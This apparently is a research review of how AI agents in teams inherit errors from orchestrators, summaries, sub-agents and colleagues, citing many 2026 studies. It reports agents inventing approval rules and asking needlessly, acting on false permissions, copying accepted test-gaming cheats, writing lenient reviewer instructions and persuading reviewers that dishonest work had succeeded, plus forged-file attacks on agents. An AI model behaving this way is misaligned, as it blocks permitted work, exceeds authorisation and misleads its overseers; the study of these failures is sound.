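Another executor had evidence that its task description was wrong. In that description, GPT-5 called *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, a film or short film. The correct book appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor still treated it as a film and guessed 1913, which the orchestrator passed on to the user. One case can't show how often this happens, but it resembles the adoption of a wrong suggestion in XYEval. Here, though, the mistake was part of the task description,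 so rejecting it would have meant departing from the assignment.

An orchestrator's brief can also include a bad method. For questions about economic growth, one orchestrator told its executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the executor. The executor did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending similar requests. On questions where they hit a blocked page, single agents still answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. A single agent can see which page failed and try another, but an orchestrator sees only the executor's final reply.

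Telling executors to report blocked pages helped GPT-5 a little. On recent growth figures, its accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached working alone. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 73% to 64%.

Some of the details that orchestrators add are helpful, so banning them all would not solve the problem either. For example, naming the author of a book called *Sebring* led an executor to the right book. Delegation also improved results in some cases. In six of eight comparisons, Qwen3-30B did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone. The problem is that orchestrators write facts and assumptions in the same way.

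### Summaries that invent rules

Compaction produces similar errors even though an agent is writing for its own later use. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models office and coding tasks. Chu could check what the agents did and wrote against a separate ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. Partway through, the agent wrote a summary, and a successor continued with only the summary and the standing instructions. Without the user's original request, the successor depended on the summary even more than most deployed agents would.

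Some summaries contained rules that did not exist. In one task, the agent was allowed to publish release notes without approval. It asked to publish them to the wrong place and was refused. It then wrote in its summary that it needed explicit approval to publish them, "likely" from the document owner.

Two AI readers compared summaries from a set of new tasks with the ledger. They confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and a false permission in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two people who checked samples of the readers' work found more errors than the readers had.

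To find out whether these sentences changed what successors did, Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and ran the successor four times with the original text. Chu then repeated this with the invented restriction replaced by neutral filler, and again with the true permission in its place. The table shows how often the successor asked for approval:

| Tasks | Original summary | Restriction replaced by filler | True permission written in |
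|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| New tasks, main planned test | 85% | 80% | 29% |
| New tasks, first follow-up | 78% | 68% | 17% |
| New tasks, second follow-up | 87% | 79% | 34% |

On the development tasks, the invented sentence clearly influenced the successor. On the new tasks, removing it had a small effect that was statistically significant only in the first follow-up (p = 0.027), where it came mostly from Qwen3-8B. Chu treats that result as fragile because the follow-up came after the main test had found no significant effect (p = 0.58).

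The new tasks differed in how the restrictions arose. Most of the restrictions followed a refused request, as in the release notes example. Deleting the false rule did not tell the successor where it was allowed to publish, so it kept asking about places that weren't allowed. Adding the permitted place, which the summary had left out, stopped most of the requests, so the successor's behaviour here depended more on that omission than on the false rule.

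False permissions were rarer but could do more harm. In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary kept only the approval. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs with the original summary, and in none after Chu replaced the sentence giving permission. Across two sets of such cases, replacing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 of 48 runs to 11. Chu had not planned the pooled comparison in advance, and all the cases that improved in that comparison came from one model. Successors given the full history instead of a summary took unauthorised actions in none of the 120 runs and four of the 48.

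Many of the invented restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 development cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval." Chu replaced a vague sentence in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. The share of summaries with confirmed invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents asked for required approvals about as often as before.

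All these models are small, and the tasks are artificial. But Chu also cites OpenAI's reports about summaries written during the training of its models. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### A weak sub-agent or delegation itself

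In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) blame weak sub-agents rather than delegation. They tested Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent searched a folder of files to answer a question with two possible answers, such as which of two characters designed a treaty. The folder contained the genuine record and forged ones that contradicted it. Each forgery could be detected in two ways. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

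Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as its orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 as its weaker sub-agent. Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery:

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model delegating to weak | Strong model delegating to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
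| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

When the folder contained no forgeries, delegation caused no errors in either product. So Haiku and Terra could handle the basic task as part of the team, but lacked the ability or the habit of spotting forgeries. A similar pattern held for eight pairs of models in the researchers' own test system, where orchestrators went wrong on 61% of questions with weaker sub-agents and 2% with equally capable ones.

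Stojanovska and colleagues, by contrast, found losses when a model delegated to itself, but the two studies tested different weak points. Wang and Mannby's questions named both possible answers, so the orchestrator had little to invent, and the hard part was judging the files. In *Lost in Delegation*, the orchestrator had to describe things it knew nothing about, and it passed the resulting errors to an equally skilled executor. Delegating to a strong model avoids the difficulty with judging files but not the errors in the orchestrator's descriptions.

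The main agent, Opus 5, was also at fault. When it opened the five forged files itself, it always noticed the missing reference line, whereas the sub-agent, Haiku, mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the problem and 21 of the 96 that included it, compared with one error in 180 when it read the files itself. Something about receiving a report made Opus less careful, even when the report contained the warning. Opus also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check, but they have not tested this directly.

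The strong models also accepted forgeries when working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice on 172 of 180 questions, and Opus 5 did so on 31. A weak sub-agent causes visible damage only with forgeries that the orchestrator would have caught on its own.

Which model is most easily misled also depends on how the false claim is presented. In a simulated version of the task with 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol always changed its answer after seeing a forged document but never when another agent merely asserted the claim. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 8% of the time after the document and 51% after the assertion. Across all the models, those more vulnerable to forged documents tended to be more resistant to assertions (a rank correlation of −0.76), which is further evidence against a single tendency to follow false claims.

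In another simulation, an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second agent that wrote the final answer. Five strong models in this second role repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. This is little evidence of gullibility, since they had no other information. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials. In the tests with outdated notes, however, even capable sub-agents repeated the old conclusion when they had the evidence to correct it.

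The forged files in this study are attacks, not well-meant plans. But when the orchestrator delegated, it never saw the forgery. It received a mistaken report from an agent that was trying to help, which is much closer to a plausible but wrong plan.

### Why agents in teams check less

A project can also fail when every brief is reasonable, because no brief covers the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people:

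(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because keeping to $1,000 meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases. In some runs a single agent handled the whole project, while in others a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent.

The share of cases caught fell in teams by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where its gap was 3 points and the others' were 12 to 17. Capability therefore doesn't predict how much a model's behaviour changes in a team.

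Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. Some explained the harm away or left it to another agent. An agent that does this is following its brief closely, which is normally what developers want.

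The researchers tested this explanation by comparing runs in which agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems to the same extent. In this comparison, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the runs were not randomly assigned to include testing. The AI that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

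The comparison is unusually useful for studying disposition because the model and its skill stayed the same. The model checked its work less when it was responsible for one part of the project than when it was responsible for all of it. A model's readiness to check its work when it is alone on a project may not carry over to another role.

Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points over the ordinary team. Making one agent responsible for safety added 26 points on its own, and the document added 15, but neither worked reliably for every model. On the news task, the combination closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points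 behind. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests why reviews can fail. The author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes gave lenient instructions to reviewers they launched themselves. The models' write-ups also convinced some reviewers that unfinished or dishonest work had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. In one project, an agent merged several approaches without flagging that one of them cheated, although it said so immediately when asked. These are one user's impressions of older models, not measurements. Much of this use was long, unsupervised work on very hard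 tasks, which the author notes probably brings out such problems more than ordinary use does.

### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

An accepted solution can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could cheat by making their code return the wrong value for that test. They also had a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected.

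In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

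Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This difference between models is better evidence for disposition than most, because every agent's instructions included the rule and an agent needed no special skill to see that the cheat broke it. The accepted cheat gave agents a working method as well as apparent permission, but Opus saw it too and did not use it.

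Seeing how to cheat and seeing that the cheat was accepted both seem to make agents more likely to cheat. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. A teammate's warning about the faulty test worked well when the record did not label the cheat, and only 20% of agents cheated. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

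Agents were much less likely to pick up cheating from another agent's notes than from earlier work in the same conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for notes by agents that had not seen a cheat.

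The difference between developers may not hold for other model versions and tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues noted that a model may copy little because it finds the cheat hard to implement, not because it is unwilling. The two studies tested different model versions on different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither supports ranking whole model families by how readily they copy a bad example.

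## Deciding when to follow, check or reject a plan

An agent should refuse a colleague's plan if it involves cheating, but following a sound plan saves work, and the agent often can't tell which kind it has received. The probability of success a plan needs before an agent should follow it depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose.

Let p be the probability that a plan is good, G the gain from following a good plan and L the loss from following a bad one. Both are measured against the result of ignoring the plan. On average, following beats ignoring when:

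pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

When the two models exchanged modelling plans, GPT-6 Luna gained 12.2 points by following GPT-6 Astra's plans on datasets where Astra had been the better modeller, and lost 13.3 on the others. Following therefore gave a net gain if p, the share of plans that came from the better modeller, was above 13.3 / 25.5, or about 0.52. Astra had been better on 18 of the 24 datasets, so p was 0.75 and Luna was right to follow. Only six of the 24 plans Astra received from Luna came from the better modeller, and Astra lost 12.7 points by following Luna's plans.

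The threshold for following a plan rises with the harm a bad plan could do. If a bad plan could delete a customer's records, and that loss would be 20 times the possible gain, the plan needs about a 95% chance of being good to be worth following. Agents seldom know this probability, but their developers can estimate it by scoring a sample of the planner's earlier plans.

### When a check is worth its cost

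An agent can also check a plan before deciding. Suppose the check passes a share H of good plans and a share F of bad ones, and costs C in the same units as G and L. The average gains over ignoring every plan are:

follow every plan: pG − (1 − p)L

follow only plans that pass: pHG − (1 − p)FL − C

Checking beats following every plan when the losses it prevents exceed the gains it throws away plus its cost:

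(1 − p)(1 − F)L > p(1 − H)G + C

Checking must also beat ignoring every plan, so its average gain has to be above zero. The table uses Luna's gains and losses and assumes a check that passes 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The figures are rounded.

| Share of plans that are good | Follow every plan | Check first, before costs | Most the check can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
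| 75% | 5.8 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 10.9 | 10.3 | never pays |

Once about 90% of plans are good, this check does more harm than good, even if it uses no extra resources, because it rejects too many good plans. It helps most when following the plans and ignoring them would give similar results.

A check that passes good and bad plans equally often never helps, because it rejects plans at random. The agent should instead follow every plan if following them helps on average, and none if it doesn't. Telling an agent to double-check a plan is therefore useful only if the agent has some ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

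AI reviewers may not reliably tell correct code from wrong code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Every reviewer accepted correct and wrong code at rates within 15 percentage points of each other.

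The two groups of reviewers therefore differed greatly in how readily they accepted code, but were similarly poor at telling good code from bad. If a plan reviewer passed 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, also a 15-point gap, it would add only about 0.2 points to Luna's average gain at p = 0.75. Plans may be easier to review than code, but the study did not include any plans.

### Errors over many steps

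Small differences in adoption add up over a long project. Suppose that 10% of an orchestrator's plans are wrong. An executor that adopts 60% of wrong plans acts on a bad plan in 6% of steps, and one that adopts 15% does so in 1.5%. Over 20 steps, their chances of acting on at least one bad plan are:

1 − 0.94^20 = 71%

1 − 0.985^20 = 26%

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that one wrong plan does not make the next more likely to be wrong. An orchestrator can easily break this assumption by repeating a false premise in every brief. The table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which all 20 plans are wrong together 10% of the time and right otherwise:

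| How errors occur | Chance of at least one bad step, adopting 60% | Chance of at least one bad step, adopting 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Each plan goes wrong independently | 71% | 26% |
| All plans share an error, and the executor decides afresh each time | 10% | 9.6% |
| All plans share an error, and the executor decides once | 6% | 1.5% |

The average number of bad steps is the same in every row, 0.3 for the more sceptical executor and 1.2 for the other. When errors are shared, bad steps are less likely to occur at all, but more of them occur together. In the middle row, the more sceptical executor is almost as likely as the other to take at least one bad step, because it has 20 chances to accept the same mistake. But when the plans are wrong, it acts on about three of them, compared with 12 for the other executor.

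Real coding projects satisfy the independence assumption in one respect but violate it in others. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

Agents made a new mistake on 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. If these mistakes were independent, 29% to 54% of chains would contain no mistakes. The observed range was 28% to 56%, so assuming independence predicts the chance of a flawless run well.

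The formula no longer works after the first mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. This was partly because harder requests tended to follow mistakes, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the original developers' code.

Different models also failed on the same projects. On their first attempts, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, there would have been fewer than one such chain. Adding a second model as a checker therefore probably gives less protection than multiplying the two models' error rates suggests.

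### What a single failure signal recovers

Each agent in these chains relied on earlier work without knowing whether it was correct, much as an executor relies on a plan's premises. Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but on average only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every hidden test.

Unnoticed mistakes caused the harm, rather than generally poor code. When the earlier code had passed its tests, agents did nearly as well building on their own work as on the developers', with a gap of less than 4 points for every model.

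Cuadron and Gupta then told agents when a request had failed verification, but gave no other details. The agent had one chance to repair its work before the next request. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. For three of the ten models, the gain could have been due to chance.

Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests after one message, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The message itself made the difference, because a fresh start on the same code without it did not help. Once agents had repaired a mistake, later requests succeeded as often as if the mistake had never happened. However, the extra round added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and it raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 percentage points.

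Adding detail to a rejection helped more than repeating it. GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one bare rejection and 54% to 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. One rejection that named the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three bare rejections.

These results show what agents can recover when something else reliably detects their mistakes. Most teams have no hidden tests, although a person who runs the program can often see that it is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta recommend that multi-agent systems send the verdict directly to the sub-agent that did the work, not only to the orchestrator, but they did not test such a system.

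### Authority to instruct and reliability of content

An executor has to decide whether another agent has the authority to instruct it and whether that agent's claims are true. AI developers have published rules that mostly concern the first decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, uses a "chain of command" to determine which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then developers, then users, and the output of tools last. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

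This ranking has no separate level for other AI agents, so a message from another agent presumably takes the rank of the channel it arrives through. A sub-agent's report returned as tool output would then rank last, while an orchestrator's brief might arrive as a user message and rank higher.

Mowshowitz also points to a new rule that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating, so an orchestrator should not brief a sub-agent to do what the orchestrator itself may not do. But a sub-agent that sees only the brief may have no way of knowing about the restriction.

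Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a Claude orchestrator the role of an operator or user towards its sub-agents. Operators are the businesses and developers who build on Claude, and Claude should treat their messages like those of "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". The orchestrator should treat what its sub-agents send back as information and need not obey any instructions in it. Claude also need not follow instructions from agents that are neither its operator nor its user, such as one negotiating for the other side.

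Under these rules, an orchestrator may tell a sub-agent to fix the Django sign-in bug. If the orchestrator's brief adds that the validators work as designed, its authority does not make that claim true, and the sub-agent can test it without disobeying. The sub-agent does not have to follow instructions that appear in a test log, but the log may be the best evidence available. Anthropic asks Claude to judge how reliable its inputs are, for example by trusting an established programming tool more than a low-quality website. Reliability is harder to judge in a report from another Claude model, which may read just as fluently when it is wrong.

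An orchestrator can therefore repeat a sub-agent's mistakes even though the sub-agent ranks below it. In the experiment with forged files, Claude Opus 5 was free to reject Claude Haiku 4.5's reports but still repeated many of their wrong answers. Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

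### Four possible remedies

Developers could have the executor solve the task before it reads the plan, have the planner state its premises in a form that can be checked, test the work against the environment, or, before choosing an executor, measure how often it adopts the plans it is given. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment directly supports testing against the environment, if the test comes from outside the agent. The evidence for the other three methods is indirect.

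**Solving the task first** prevents the plan from shaping the executor's answer. In the study of faults in heavy vehicles, an agent that had not seen the reporter's mistaken theory found the correct cause. But a disagreement between the plan and the executor does not show which is wrong. Suppose that the plan is right 90% of the time and the executor 80%, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. In 100 cases, they disagree in 28 on average, and the plan is right in 18 of those, or 64%. The executor should therefore check when they disagree rather than prefer its own answer.

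Working independently also gives up much of the time that a plan saves. Astra finished much faster with Luna's plans, and would have lost that advantage by solving each task first. A faster approach is for the executor to independently judge only the most important question, such as what is causing a bug.

**Stating premises in a checkable form** means giving a test with each claim. For example, the planner could replace the claim that the validators work as designed with "I assume that the validators reject a username ending in a line break. I have not tested this. To check, pass one directly to a validator." The executor then knows that the claim is a guess and can test it in seconds.

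Two earlier results suggest this could work. Models gave in to wrong puzzle answers far less often when a single clue ruled the answer out, and GPT-5.6-sol rejected most impossible sub-goals once it had the relevant facts about the board. Unlike a curated handoff, this remedy doesn't require anyone to know in advance which claims are wrong. However, a planner can list only the premises it notices, and GPT-5 may not have recognised that it was making an assumption when it called a novel a film.

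**Testing against the environment** works only if the test can expose the error. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent can build the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests.

Some work is also hard to test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can verify much of the output of software work, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. They add that long-term planning has no ground truth for whether a plan is the best one, and that early errors compound with every later step. In such cases, a developer may have to rely on checking the plan's individual premises.

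**Before choosing an executor**, a developer could measure how often each model follows wrong plans and avoid those that do so too often. The measurement should use the developer's own tasks and kinds of plan, because the ranking of models in XYEval changed from one benchmark to another. It should also test the model in the role it will have, since Claude models checked their work less in a team than alone. In a team, making one agent responsible for safety might help more than replacing the model.

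With 20 wrong plans per model, a developer could usually tell an adoption rate of 60% from one of 15%, but reliably telling 25% from 15% would take about 250. The developer should also test each model on good plans.

### The cost of too much doubt

A less sceptical executor can be the better choice. In the signal detection example, model A follows 95% of right plans and 50% of wrong ones, while model B follows 80% and 21%. If 10% of plans are wrong and the gains and losses match Luna's, A gains an average of 9.8 points per plan and B gains 8.5. B becomes the better executor only when following a wrong plan loses more than about 57 points, nearly five times the gain from following a right one.

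Warnings involve the same trade-off. Telling models that advice might be manipulative raised their scores when the advice was bad and lowered them when it was good. Given the sizes of these effects, the warning helps on average only if more than 46% of the advice is bad. If 10% is bad, the warning lowers the average score by about 12 points.

A false alarm does less harm when it makes an agent recheck its work than when it makes the agent reject a plan, because rejection loses whatever the plan would have contributed. Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told agents that correct work had failed. The work was still correct after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of telling agents when their work had failed.

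Doubting a plan also takes up people's time if the agent keeps stopping to ask about it. Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) lists checking in more often than a simple task requires as a fault. In the study of summaries, agents that inherited made-up restrictions often asked for approval they didn't need.

Finally, a sceptical agent may ignore instructions that are binding. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. The airline gives no reason, but a new employee would probably guess that it does not want to appear to predict delays. An agent that demanded evidence before obeying would break a sensible rule.

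An agent can follow a binding instruction and still say that it looks mistaken. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to voice its concerns but attempt the fix as requested. An agent told to change only the forms file in a Django project should therefore change only that file, but report that the validators still accept the bad usernames.
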